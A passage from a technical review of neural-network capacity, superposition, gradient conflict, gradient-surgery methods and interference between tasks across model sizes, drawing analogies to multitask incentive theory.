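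The formula comes from an artificial task, so it may not hold elsewhere. Scherlis and colleagues found the same three states when they trained small networks with other activation functions (the rule by which a unit turns its input into an output). They also compared an earlier model from researchers at Anthropic, in which the network must compress a list of features and then recover it. The three states appeared there too, but capacities often stayed near a half because features paired off in opposite directions. A small change in importance may then leave every capacity unchanged.

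The formula also assumes that every feature stays in the training objective, but reinforcement learning may give no weight to an ability learned in pretraining. The formula gives the allocation of capacity that training on fixed importances would eventually reach, but not how quickly a pretrained network would lose an ability that no longer affects its loss.

### Whether real models have capacity to spare

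Measuring how much real models can store is one way to investigate whether they ever fill all their dimensions, as in the table's row of full dimensions. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models on random sequences of 64 tokens. Each token came from a list of 2,048, so a sequence contained exactly 704 bits of information and no pattern that a model could use as a shortcut. A model that has memorized a sequence assigns it a high probability, so the model can be used to encode the sequence in fewer bits. The number of bits saved is the amount memorized.

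The models memorized small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total amount memorized levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, for models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. Storing each parameter in 32 bits rather than 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used for memorization.

Other methods give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that Allen-Zhu and Li estimated about 2 bits per parameter using invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only 0.78 for networks trained on random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found 2.00 for an adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained on top of a fixed model. That figure is a lower bound, and several runs on other models gave zero because training ended before the adapter had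 properly stored a single sequence. The number of bits per parameter depends on the material, the network and the length of training. The more consistent finding is that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

By any of these figures, pretraining data is far too large to memorize. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which take up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store about 3.6 gigabytes, so the data is some 2,000 times too large. Text is repetitive, but even if it could be compressed tenfold, the data would still be 200 times too large. Lu and colleagues estimated that memorizing just the facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

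A network with a full memory may still be able to learn a new skill without losing an old one. When Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with ordinary text, models memorized individual passages until they ran out of capacity. With still more data, they memorized less of each passage and became better at predicting text they had not seen. One explanation Morris and colleagues offer is that a network short of space has to share information between examples. If so, a shortage of space makes a network more likely to learn patterns that many tasks can use, and those tasks do not compete for the space the patterns occupy.

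### Superposition in language models

A language model has fewer dimensions than parameters. It has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, along with many abstract ideas, in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) asked how the resulting loss depends on the number of dimensions, m. They trained a toy network to recover features from a compressed version, with some features more common than others. They controlled how many features the network represented by adjusting a setting that shrinks or lengthens the feature vectors during training.

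When superposition was weak, a network of width m represented roughly the m most common features and ignored the rest. Its loss was proportional to the total frequency of the features it ignored. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, this total falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1). With α = 1.2, quadrupling the width reduces the loss by only about a quarter.

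When superposition was strong, the network represented every feature and its loss came from the overlaps. No arrangement can make these overlaps vanish. If ν vectors of length 1 share m dimensions, with ν at least as large as m, then at least one pair has a squared overlap of

(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)) or more

When a network spreads many more feature vectors than it has dimensions evenly across m dimensions, the mean squared overlap between them is close to 1/m. The loss in toy networks also fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies, so making a network four times as wide cut its loss by about three quarters. Among toy networks of the same width, those with stronger superposition had a lower loss, which suggests why training might favor overlapping features over leaving some out.

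Liu and colleagues then studied four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated tokens as features and measured the overlaps in the final layer, where each token has its own vector. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04). Both results fit strong superposition.

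Suppose that 50,000 tokens share 4,000 dimensions as evenly as possible. Each then has 4,000/50,000, or 0.08, of a dimension by Scherlis and colleagues' definition. The squared overlap between any two is only about 0.00023, so if ten other features are active, they cause a squared interference of about 0.0023, on a scale where the feature's own signal is 1. A model can therefore have far fewer dimensions than features and still have very little interference at any given moment.

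### Fixed tasks and endless pretraining

The shadow price of a dimension can fall to zero only if the list of features is finite. If a network needs only the features that a dozen fixed tasks use, the shadow price is zero once the network is wide enough to give each feature its own dimension, as in the example with three dimensions. In pretraining, there are always rarer features to learn, such as an obscure programming language or the history of a small town. Under weak superposition, one more dimension lowers the loss by the frequency of the most common feature not yet represented, which is small but never zero. Under strong superposition, with a loss of c/m for some constant c, one more dimension lowers the loss by about c/m². Doubling the width cuts this reduction to a quarter, but no finite width makes it zero while features outnumber dimensions.

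Scherlis and colleagues' formula suggests that a positive shadow price does not put every unrewarded task at risk. In an example where the kurtosis stays at 9 and the original three features keep their importances of 1, 1 and 0.5, the network now has six dimensions and eight additional, rarer features, each with an importance of 0.2. The original three get a full dimension each, and the eight rare ones share the remaining three dimensions, with 0.375 each. The shadow price is 0.28, so capacity is still scarce. If the importance of one rare feature rises to 1, that feature gets a full dimension and the price rises to 0.37. The other seven rare features fall to 0.286 each, while the original three keep their full dimensions.

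The risk that a particular ability will be crowded out therefore depends on its distance from the margin. As a model gets wider, λ falls and more features lie above it. An ability that matters a lot in pretraining could become safe from crowding out long before the model had spare dimensions. A new reward would then degrade abilities that matter little to the training loss and that few evaluations are likely to cover. Someone who tested only common skills might conclude that the distortion had disappeared.

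Language models in strong superposition do not give even common tokens a full dimension, so these tokens are probably only partly protected from interference. In the toy network of Liu and colleagues, the most common features had longer vectors and smaller overlaps. About m²/2 features had such small overlaps, where m is the network's width, so doubling the width roughly quadruples their number rather than doubling it, as it would with one feature per dimension.

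These results may not carry over to rewarded tasks. Liu and colleagues measured vectors that represent tokens, while a task such as checking a proof probably depends on more abstract features in earlier layers. They also did not solve their toy model exactly. They expect losses from processing, as opposed to representation, to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have tended to add layers more than dimensions.

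Too little training can also look like too few dimensions. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained toy networks to reproduce 1,024 features. Without superposition, the networks learned features in order of frequency, so rare ones went unlearned for a long time. In one case the loss fell with training time t as 1/t^0.09, so halving it would take about 2,000 times as many steps. With superposition, when the networks had to fit the features into fewer dimensions, they learned common and rare features in parallel. Through the middle of training, the loss then fell roughly as 1/t, so doubling the number of steps halved it.

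The narrower networks still ended with a higher loss because their number of dimensions limited their performance. Until late in training, though, the main constraint was training time. If a model lacks some rare skill, longer training might supply it without any extra width. Researchers can't attribute a gap between two models to capacity unless both have trained long enough to use their capacity.

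### Tasks performed at the same time

So far, the competition has been over what a network represents, but a network that has learned two tasks perfectly may still be unable to do both at once. Psychologists have studied this problem because it may explain why mental effort feels unpleasant. In six experiments, Kool and co-authors (2010) found that people tended to choose less demanding mental work over more demanding work, and that neither avoiding mistakes nor saving time fully explained the preference.

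An older explanation for limits on multitasking was that the brain has one central pool of mental resources. Feng, Schwemmer and colleagues (2014), in *Multitasking versus multiplexing*, doubt this, partly because the region most involved in mental control contains about three billion neurons. They attribute the limits to tasks sharing representations. Most people can learn to repeat spoken words while typing out a written text, because repeating uses hearing and speech while typing uses sight and the fingers. Reading aloud while taking dictation is much harder, because both tasks need representations of sounds and spellings, but for different words. On this view, the brain uses concentration to prevent such conflicts by restricting how many tasks run at once.

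Feng and colleagues tested the idea in simple networks with many pathways, each leading from one pair of inputs to one pair of outputs. Extra connections between the pathways let them interfere. A control signal could switch each pathway on or off, and nothing limited how many could be on. They then searched for the settings that gave the best overall performance. The best number of active pathways dropped steeply as soon as the pathways overlapped at all, and network size made almost no difference.

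*A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking* (Alon, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) represents multitasking as a graph, with n inputs as points on one side, n outputs as points on the other, and each task as a line from an input to an output. Two tasks interfere if a third task connects the input of one to the output of the other. For example, a person might try to name the colour of a printed word aloud while pressing a button to show what the word is. These tasks have different inputs and outputs, but reading aloud connects the word to speech, so the printed word interferes with the spoken answer.

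Alon and colleagues prove that if every input and output takes part in d tasks, there is a set of n tasks, with no input or output in common, of which at most 9n/√d can run together without interference. This limit is 30% of the set at d = 900 and 15% at d = 3,600. Below d = 81 the bound exceeds n, so it sets no limit. For sets of this size, adding layers makes the guarantee worse. Small sets can do better, because some networks allow half of any sufficiently small set to run together.

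The effect of network size depends on who chooses the tasks. In *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*, Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2017) tested the graph approach on 480 small networks that had each learned between 4 and 30 tasks. The graph predicted almost exactly how many tasks a network could perform together with 90% accuracy. They then calculated what happens as networks grow while the average overlap stays fixed.

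| Work | What it counts | Effect of more overlap | Effect of a larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Pathways switched on at the best settings | Steep fall | Almost none |
| Alon and colleagues | Compatible tasks within the worst set of n | The upper limit falls as 1/√d | The upper limit rises in proportion to n |
| Petri and colleagues, maximum | Compatible tasks when one may choose them freely | Fall | Rise in proportion to size |
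| Petri and colleagues, expected | Compatible tasks within a random selection | Fall | Rise much more slowly than size |

The expected number is more relevant to a system that does not control what its users ask for. Petri and colleagues conclude that a larger network does not remove the tradeoff.

A larger network has room to give each task a separate pathway. The usual explanation for why it shares pathways instead is that sharing speeds up learning. In *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, Musslick, Öczimder and colleagues (2018) suggest that limits on multitasking may come from a tradeoff in which shared representations make learning more efficient. Feng and colleagues add that people may be able to learn to do two conflicting tasks together, but that this would probably take a lot of practice and a new set of units for one of the tasks. The interference therefore comes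 from how the network has used its units, and adding more helps only if training uses them to separate the tasks.

If these theories are right, the positive C₁₂ that Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed for the teacher may partly reflect interference between tasks, which an artificial network could have without any reluctance to exert effort. A later paper by Petri and others (2024) takes up the connection between interference and effort cost by trying to quantify the cost of controlled processing relative to automatic processing.

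### One answer with several qualities

The graph models' result that size does little to help does not cover the qualities of a single answer, such as a program that must both pass its tests and be easy to read. The result would be troubling for AI if it did. Alon and colleagues assume that tasks performed together never share an input or an output, while correctness and readability share both. Petri and colleagues allow tasks to share an output, but they treat any such pair as unable to run together. Taken literally, that would mean no model could write a program that was both correct and readable.

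The rule makes sense for the tasks it was meant for, which demand different responses from the same output, as when a person would have to say "red" and "green" at once. But one text can be both correct and readable. Petri and colleagues distinguish independent parallelism, in which a network carries out separate processes side by side, from interactive parallelism, in which it combines many constraints into one result. Their limits apply to the independent kind. Writing a good answer is mostly the interactive kind, where shared representations help because a model can use the same representation of what a program does both to make the program work and to name its variables.

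Some qualities of an answer conflict for reasons unrelated to the network's capacity. A summary can't stay under fifty words and also include every detail of a long report, even if the network that writes it has unlimited dimensions.

The limits on multitasking might apply when one answer requires separate work on separate material, such as translating a letter while checking the figures in an invoice. Even then, a language model can take the jobs in turn, because it produces its answer one token at a time. Feng and colleagues do not analyze this alternation. It avoids interference but requires more tokens, so the relevant limit becomes computation per answer. Shared representations can still do harm during training, when a gradient step that makes the model's programs more likely to pass their tests also changes parameters that their readability depends on.

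## Conflicting gradients and what they do and do not show

A gradient step that improves one quality of a model's answers may harm another, help it, or leave it unchanged. The gradients of two qualities conflict when the parameter changes that would help one would harm the other. Researchers can measure conflict at every step of training, but it does not by itself show that a network is short of capacity. Gradients can conflict throughout a training run that ends with both tasks solved, and an unrewarded ability can get worse in a network that has room for it.

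### The effect of one step on another task

Write gᵢ for the gradient of task i's loss. Training on task i alone with step size η changes the parameters by −ηgᵢ. To find the effect on task j, multiply the change in each parameter by the rate at which task j's loss responds to that parameter, and add up the results:

change in Lⱼ ≈ −η(gᵢ · gⱼ)

*Proactive Gradient Conflict Mitigation in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses this approximation to define conflict. If the inner product gᵢ · gⱼ is negative, a small step for task i raises task j's loss. The inner product has the same sign as the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so they conflict when the angle is more than 90 degrees.

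The approximation leaves out curvature, the change in task j's gradient along the step. Curvature adds a term proportional to η², which is tiny for small steps but is the only term left when the inner product is zero.

### Movement as a cost

A gradient step is also the answer to a problem that an economist would recognize. Suppose we choose a change d in the parameters to maximize

−gᵢ · d − ‖d‖²/(2η)

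The first term is the expected fall in task i's loss, and the second is a penalty that grows with the square of the distance moved. The sum is largest where −gᵢ − d/η = 0, which gives d = −ηgᵢ, the ordinary gradient step.

A gradient step on task i solves the same problem as Gibbons's worker, who chooses his actions to maximize his bonus minus a separable quadratic cost. The step size η corresponds to the bonus rate, and each parameter is an action with its own cost. The worker's effort is worth b(f · g) to his employer, and the step is worth η(gᵢ · gⱼ) to task j. The angle between the two vectors determines whether the employer or task j gains or loses, and either can lose even when no resource has run out.

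Unlike effort cost, the penalty on movement is not borne by anyone, and it resets to zero after each step. A teacher finds the ninth hour of work harder than the first, but the thousandth gradient step is penalized no more than the first. Training can therefore move the parameters a long way unless the developer adds a separate penalty on the total distance.

### Conflict on the way to a solution

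A model with two parameters is enough to distinguish conflict between gradients from scarcity of capacity. Let its output be θ · x, the inner product of its parameters θ with an input x, and let the loss on each task be half the squared error. Task 1 has input (1, 0) and target 1. Task 2 has input (0.5, 0.866) and target −1. Both inputs have length 1, and their inner product, or overlap, is 0.5.

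At θ = (0, 0), the gradients are (−1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866). Their inner product is −0.5, so they conflict. A step of size 0.1 on task 1 alone lowers that task's loss from 0.5 to 0.405 and raises task 2's loss from 0.5 to 0.551. The first-order formula predicts a rise of 0.05, and curvature accounts for the remaining 0.001.

Yet θ = (1, −1.73) solves both tasks exactly. Training on the sum of the two losses reaches this solution from the origin, and the cosine between the gradients is −0.5 at every step. Each task's error shrinks more slowly than it would if that task were trained alone, because part of each step cancels. The rate is proportional to 1 minus the overlap, so here it is halved. With an overlap of 0.99, a solution would still exist, but training would take about a hundred times as long as on one task.

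Now give the model a single parameter, with both inputs equal to 1. Its output on both tasks is θ, which cannot be 1 and −1 at once. With equal weights, training settles at θ = 0 and leaves a loss of 0.5 on each task. Giving more weight to task 1 moves θ towards 1 and makes task 2 worse. A second parameter would remove this trade-off if it let the model represent the two inputs differently, so the loss passes the test for a shortage in the model. (If the tasks really demanded opposite answers to the same question, no number of parameters would help.)

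The gradients conflict throughout training in both models, so counting conflicts would not distinguish them. Only the model with one parameter has to do worse on one task to do better on the other.

### When only one task earns a reward

So far, training has included both tasks. In this example, task 2 is unrewarded: the two-parameter model starts at θ = (−0.5, −0.866), which solves task 2, and trains only on task 1. Task 1's gradient changes only the first parameter, which rises from −0.5 to 1. Task 1's output reaches its target, while task 2's output moves from its target of −1 to −0.25.

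Measuring gradient conflict before training would not have predicted the interference. Task 2 starts with no error, so its gradient is zero, and so is its inner product with any other gradient. The first increase in task 2's error comes from curvature, and the gradients begin to conflict only after that error has started to rise.

The model had enough capacity for both tasks, since the solution (1, −1.73) was available throughout. The reward also did not favor doing task 2 badly. Training changed the first parameter because task 1 required it, but no reward led it to adjust the second parameter to compensate. Any positive weight on task 2, however small, would eventually have brought the model to the solution for both. The teacher's school could not solve its problem this way, because both tasks kept requiring her effort for as long as she worked.

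Even so, this drift is closer to the teacher's cost substitution than it first appears. The cost of movement is separable across parameters, but we can rewrite it in terms of tasks. Let u₁ be the rise in task 1's output and u₂ the fall in task 2's output, so that both are improvements when the model starts from the origin. The smallest possible movement cost, with η set to 1, is

C = ⅔(u₁² + u₁u₂ + u₂²)

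The cross term C₁₂ is ⅔ and C₂₂ is 4/3, so task 2 loses half a unit for each unit task 1 gains. The teacher with c = 0.5 reduced discussion at the same rate. So overlap between tasks can produce a positive C₁₂ even when no one dislikes effort and the network has spare capacity.

Overlap can also help. Suppose the target for task 2 is 1 instead of −1, and the model starts from the origin. Training on task 1 alone then moves task 2's output from 0 to 0.5, which halves its error.

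Both effects are small when the overlap is small. If the inputs overlap by 0.01 and the model again starts with task 2 solved at −1, training on task 1 moves task 2's output by only about 0.01. Because the loss depends on the squared error, task 2's final loss is more than 5,000 times smaller than with an overlap of 0.5.

### Overlap in large networks

Directions chosen at random overlap less in higher dimensions. The squared cosines between a direction and the n perpendicular axes of an n-dimensional space add to 1, so on average each is 1/n. A typical cosine between random directions is therefore about 1/√n, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. A gradient has one dimension for each network parameter, so with a billion parameters the typical cosine between random directions is about 0.00003.

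If gradients were random, a large model could learn an unrelated task with almost no effect on its other abilities, but these small effects could add up over many tasks. With typical overlaps of 0.01, learning a hundred unrelated tasks, each requiring a movement of length 1, would shift another task's output by about 0.1, because some of the shifts cancel. Shifting the output by 1 would take about 10,000 such tasks. The interference from unrelated tasks therefore depends on their number relative to the number of dimensions.

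The gradients of related tasks, such as making a program work and making it readable, aren't random, because the tasks share representations. Adding parameters doesn't necessarily separate such tasks. If we copy each coordinate of the inputs in the two-parameter example and rescale the inputs to keep their length at 1, they become (0.707, 0, 0.707, 0) and (0.354, 0.612, 0.354, 0.612). The model has twice as many parameters, but the overlap is still 0.5.

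Scale should therefore reduce interference more reliably between unrelated tasks than between related ones. A developer who rewards one quality of an answer and neglects another is usually dealing with related tasks.

### How often gradients conflict

Conflict appears to be rare in pretraining. *PiKE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on text in six languages and a 750-million-parameter model on English text from six domains. It treated each language or domain as a task and tracked the cosines between the tasks' gradients. The cosines started high and fell during training. They seldom dropped below −0.1 between languages, with English and German closely aligned, and stayed mostly positive between the English domains.

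Little conflict between gradients did not guarantee that every task could improve at once. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on English, Hindi and German. They compared training on equal shares of the three languages with their own method, which adjusts the shares during training. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

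| Mixture | English | Hindi | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 11.13 | 4.45 | 9.29 |
| Adjusted shares | 9.49 | 5.32 | 13.87 |

English improved while Hindi and especially German got worse, probably because each batch holds a fixed number of training examples, so more English examples mean fewer German ones. This is a shortage of training examples, which neither the number of parameters nor the angle between gradients would show.

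Zhang and colleagues reached a less reassuring conclusion about vision models. They trained three sizes of the Swin Transformer, an image model, to label objects, estimate distances and find the orientation of surfaces in photographs of rooms. They counted how often the gradients of two tasks had negative cosine similarity.

| Model | Gradients in conflict | Labelling score (higher is better) | Average error in surface angle |
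|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 37.42% | 55.22 | 27.47° |
| Base | 40.34% | 59.60 | 25.88° |
| Large | 41.84% | 61.34 | 25.09° |

Zhang and colleagues measured how often gradients conflict, not how strongly, although they describe the conflict as more severe in larger models. A cosine of −0.001 between two gradients counts as much as a cosine of −0.9, and unrelated gradients would conflict half the time by chance. The rise in conflicts from 37% to 42% could therefore mean that gradients in the larger models were closer to perpendicular, which would make each conflict less harmful.

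Larger models also did better on all three tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the larger models' greater capacity and pretraining knowledge may explain this. The scores come from joint training, so they do not show how much a larger model lost or gained compared with training on one task alone.

The findings of Li and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues can both be true, because the cosines are often negative but close to zero, which makes the conflicts weak. The tasks also differ, since Li and colleagues' tasks all consist of predicting text, while the vision tasks require different kinds of output from the same image. Neither experiment tracks an ability after it has been dropped from the training objective.

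### Whether conflict predicts worse performance

Gradient conflict occurs at a single step of training, while negative transfer is an outcome of training as a whole. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, measure negative transfer as the rise in test error when a model also learns from other data, compared with the same method without that data. Experiments have given little support to the idea that many conflicts cause a large rise in error.

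In *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?*, Mueller, Andrews and Dredze (2022) trained versions of the language model T5 on two collections of language tasks. Some versions had a separate output module for each task, while others shared all parameters across tasks. The two designs showed similar patterns in the angles between gradients and in the gains and losses from joint training.

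Those gains and losses varied widely between tasks. In the fully shared model, joint training raised accuracy from 59.3% to 68.5% on RTE, a small set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. It lowered accuracy from 80.6% to 79.0% on MNLI, a much larger set of similar questions.

When Mueller and colleagues removed the words that identified each task, gradients conflicted slightly less late in training, as measured by the angles between them, but performance fell, and accuracy on RTE dropped to 51.0%. A model that can't distinguish its tasks may have similar gradients for all of them and still perform badly.

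In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) tested the relationship more directly. They divided a collection of small photographs into 20 classification tasks, such as distinguishing kinds of fish. For each of three target tasks, they trained networks on random selections of 2, 5, 10 or 20 tasks and measured how closely the target's gradient matched the combined gradient.

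A poorer match was associated with worse results on several measures of the training process, including sharpness, which is how much the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. But the match had almost no correlation with accuracy on new photographs. For the fish task, the selection with the poorest match gave the highest accuracy.

Joint training also affected accuracy on new examples long before training finished, even when the networks being compared had the same training loss. Negative transfer in these experiments therefore can't be just a failure to fit the training data. Extra tasks change what a network learns from its examples, sometimes for the better, and the amount of gradient conflict does not predict whether the change will help or hurt.

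Conflict could still matter for an unrewarded task. In these experiments, all the tasks stayed in training, so if one step harmed a task, later steps could repair the damage. If no reward covers readability, later steps have no particular tendency to repair damage to it. Measuring conflict is most informative when it includes a loss for the neglected quality and continues throughout training, but few developers have such a loss for qualities they find hard to measure.

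### Gradient surgery

If conflict were the main problem, removing it from each step should help. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a method called PCGrad that does this. When two gradients conflict, PCGrad subtracts from each the part that points against the other:

gᵢ ← gᵢ − ((gᵢ · gⱼ)/‖gⱼ‖²) gⱼ

If two tasks' gradients do not conflict, PCGrad leaves them unchanged. With more than two tasks, it compares each task's gradient with the others in random order, then sums the resulting gradients to make the step.

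Yu and colleagues expect conflicting gradients to cause trouble when the gradients also differ greatly in size and the curvature is high. The larger gradient then dominates the step, and because of the curvature, the step improves that task less than expected and harms the other task more. They do not claim that conflict is harmful by itself, since averaging the gradients still lowers the total loss if the step is small enough.

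At the origin of the two-parameter example, the gradients have equal lengths. PCGrad changes them to (−0.75, 0.433) and (0, 0.866), which add up to (−0.75, 1.299). This is 1.5 times the ordinary sum, so PCGrad has the same effect here as increasing the step size by half.

PCGrad makes more difference if task 1's gradient is ten times as long, at (−10, 0). An ordinary step then raises task 2's loss by about 4η, while a PCGrad step lowers it by 0.75η. Task 1 still improves, by 75η instead of 95η. But weighting the original gradients by 1.05 for task 1 and 6 for task 2 gives the same step. With two tasks, a PCGrad step is always a weighted sum of the original gradients, although the weights may change between steps.

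When the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, surgery removes both completely. In the one-parameter example, PCGrad would never move from a starting point between −1 and 1, even though θ = 0 gives the lowest total loss. Yu and colleagues' main convergence theorem, which covers two tasks with convex (bowl-shaped) losses, allows this outcome. They argue that it is unlikely in practice because gradients estimated from small batches of data are noisy and rarely exact opposites.

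Yu and colleagues reported large benefits from PCGrad, including an improvement of more than 30 percentage points on a set of reinforcement-learning tasks. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which presents a rival method, CAGrad, argues that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and depends heavily on the random order of the tasks. This suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient is not always right.

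A broader criticism is that simpler methods work as well. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared PCGrad and several similar methods with minimizing the plain sum of the losses. They combined the plain sum with standard techniques against overfitting, such as stopping early or randomly switching off units during training. No specialized method consistently beat it in image classification or reinforcement learning. Kurin and colleagues think such methods may help mainly by reducing overfitting, which standard techniques can do with less computation.

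In large experiments on language and vision, *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) compared specialized methods with an ordinary weighted average of the losses, whose weights did not have to be equal. The specialized methods gave no improvement over ordinary training. We would expect this from the two-task arithmetic if good fixed weights can achieve most of what weights that change at each step can.

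Some later experiments do favor the specialized methods. Zhang and colleagues trained SAM, a pretrained image model, on the same three tasks as the Swin models and compared it with separate models for each task. They also tried sparse training, which updates only a selected subset of the parameters, here about 31%.

| Training method | Gradients in conflict | Average performance compared with separate models |
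|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 31.89% | 6.8% worse |
| Equal weights, sparse training | 26.33% | 5.3% worse |
| PCGrad | 33.69% | 4.6% worse |
| CAGrad | 34.26% | 1.8% better |

CAGrad did much better than equal weights, but gradients conflicted more often under CAGrad. Methods like CAGrad change the update step after a conflict has arisen, so they can reduce the harm without making conflict rarer. Well-chosen fixed weights might also have done as well as CAGrad, as Xin and colleagues' results suggest, but the comparison with equal weights doesn't test this.

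Sparse training reduced conflict and improved performance even though it left fewer parameters to train. A shortage of trainable parameters therefore probably does not explain the interference in this model. Joint training on all three tasks with equal weights slightly improved labelling and distance estimates, but raised the average error in surface angle from 19.3 to 22.3 degrees.

In 2025 experiments on language models, Li and colleagues found that PCGrad did about as well as ordinary data mixing. This would be expected if gradients rarely conflict, because PCGrad then has little to change. PCGrad also has to store a separate gradient for each task, which takes a lot of memory in large models. Li and colleagues tested it in pretraining, on models of at most 1 billion parameters. Gradients could conflict differently in reinforcement learning on a much larger model, where a reward may cover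 only a few of the model's abilities.

Gradient surgery can't protect an ability that training doesn't measure. To protect readability, PCGrad would need a readability gradient, which requires examples of programs and a loss that scores how readable they are. A developer with such a loss could include it in training. Even with a loss for the ability, PCGrad would not have changed the first step in the drift example, because task 2 was already solved and its gradient was zero. Projection methods for safety training face the same difficulty when a model already behaves well, because the directions worth protecting may have no gradient until training has started to damage that behavior.

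## Interference between tasks measured at different model sizes

The most direct way to find out whether tasks interfere is to train one model on all of them, train a separate model on each, and compare the results. Repeating the comparison with larger models shows whether a shortage of parameters caused the interference.

Most experiments of this kind train the model on every task throughout. An unrewarded task gets no further training, so experiments that train a model on one task and then on another are a closer match, but their results are harder to reconcile with each other.

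### Translation between languages

Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, studied models that translate between English and up to 15 other languages. They measured the interference that one language pair suffers as

I = (L_bi − L_multi) / L_bi

L_bi is the loss of a model trained only on that pair, and L_multi is the loss of an equally large model trained on several pairs, measured on the same pair. If the two losses are 2.0 and 2.1, I is −0.05, which means joint training raised the loss by 5%. Negative values mean interference and positive values mean synergy.

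The models came in four sizes, from 11 million to about 705 million parameters, with wider layers in the larger models. In one case, the language pair of interest had 15 million example sentences, or 20% of the training data. Interference from the other languages was severe at 11 million and 44 million parameters and gone at 176 million. At 705 million there was significant synergy, meaning that training on the other languages helped this pair. In the teacher's terms, C₁₂ went from positive to negative.

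Interference depended on the number of parameters relative to the amount of data. When Shaham and colleagues added data in other languages, a model with 176 million parameters and 15.2 million English–Spanish examples switched from synergy to interference at the same point as a model with 44 million parameters and 3.8 million examples. Both had about 12 parameters per English–Spanish example. A developer who enlarges a model and its training data at the same rate might therefore see little reduction in interference.

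The effect of adding other languages also depended on model size. In the two smaller models, more data in other languages worsened performance on Spanish. In the largest model, with 3.8 million Spanish examples, the loss on Spanish fell by more than 10% when the other languages had 32 times as much data. The number and choice of other languages made little difference unless the language of interest had very few examples. Translation into English suffered interference only in the smallest model, perhaps because all the language pairs then share an output language.

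A badly chosen data mix can look like scarce capacity. Developers often show rare languages to a model more often than their share of the data would imply. They do this with a sampling temperature T, which makes the chance of drawing an example from a language proportional to

(the language's share of the data)^(1/T)

The data contained about 332 times as many examples for Czech as for Gujarati, and at T = 1 the model trains on them in that ratio. At T = 5, a common setting, the ratio falls to 3.2, so the model trains on much less Czech than a separate Czech model does.

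In the two smaller models, raising the sampling temperature T from 1 to 4 usually helped rare languages at the expense of common ones, as we would expect if languages compete for parameters. In the two larger models, values of 3 or more clearly hurt performance, and values of 1 or 2 were often better for both rare and common languages. A researcher who tried only T = 5 would have found interference in a large model and might have attributed it to the model's size. Shaham and colleagues suspect that some earlier reports of severe interference came from such values of T.

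### The competition barrier between kinds of data

Text, images and speech differ more from one another than two languages do. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, asked whether scale can overcome interference between such kinds of data, or modalities. They ran more than 250 experiments with seven modalities, including computer code and descriptions of molecules. When a model with N parameters trains on equal amounts of two modalities, their formula for its loss is

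L = ½(L₁ + L₂) − S + A/N^α + B/D^β

L₁ and L₂ are the losses of two separate models of size N, each with the same number of tokens of its modality as the joint model gets. D is the total number of tokens. The constant S is the synergy, the most that joint training could ever lower the loss. The last two terms are the competition between the modalities, which shrinks as the model and the data grow. Joint training beats separate training when

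S > A/N^α + B/D^β

Aghajanyan and colleagues call the point where the two sides are equal the competition barrier. Suppose that S is 0.10, the parameter term is 0.12 and the data term is 0.06, with both exponents at 0.3. Joint training is then worse by 0.08. Ten times as many parameters and tokens would halve both competition terms, and joint training would be better by 0.01. If only the parameters increased, the model would need about 39 times as many to break even. If the data term were above 0.10, no number of parameters would be enough.

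For speech and text, the fitted formula predicted that a model with 28.35 billion parameters, trained on 45.12 billion tokens, would reach the barrier with the least compute. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and it crossed the barrier. This result is good evidence for the formula because the formula was fitted to models with at most 6.7 billion parameters, but it covers only one crossing for one pair of modalities.

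Part of the optimistic conclusion also follows from the form of the formula. S stays constant while the competition terms shrink towards zero, so any pair with a positive S must eventually benefit from joint training. The loss is an average over both modalities, so it doesn't show whether a neglected task got worse. A joint model can cross the barrier by improving a lot on speech while getting slightly worse at text.

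Smaller models also tended to improve on one modality at a time. In one run with 2.7 billion parameters, the model made no progress on speech for about 15,000 steps, although its average performance kept improving. These pauses were rarer in larger models. Someone who stopped training during a pause could mistake the delay for a lasting loss of performance.

### Hundreds of languages

Later experiments have separated interference caused by a shortage of parameters from other kinds of interference. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and more than 400 languages. It compares multilingual models with one-language models of the same size trained on the same total number of tokens. Adding languages raised the loss on each language, but by less in larger models.

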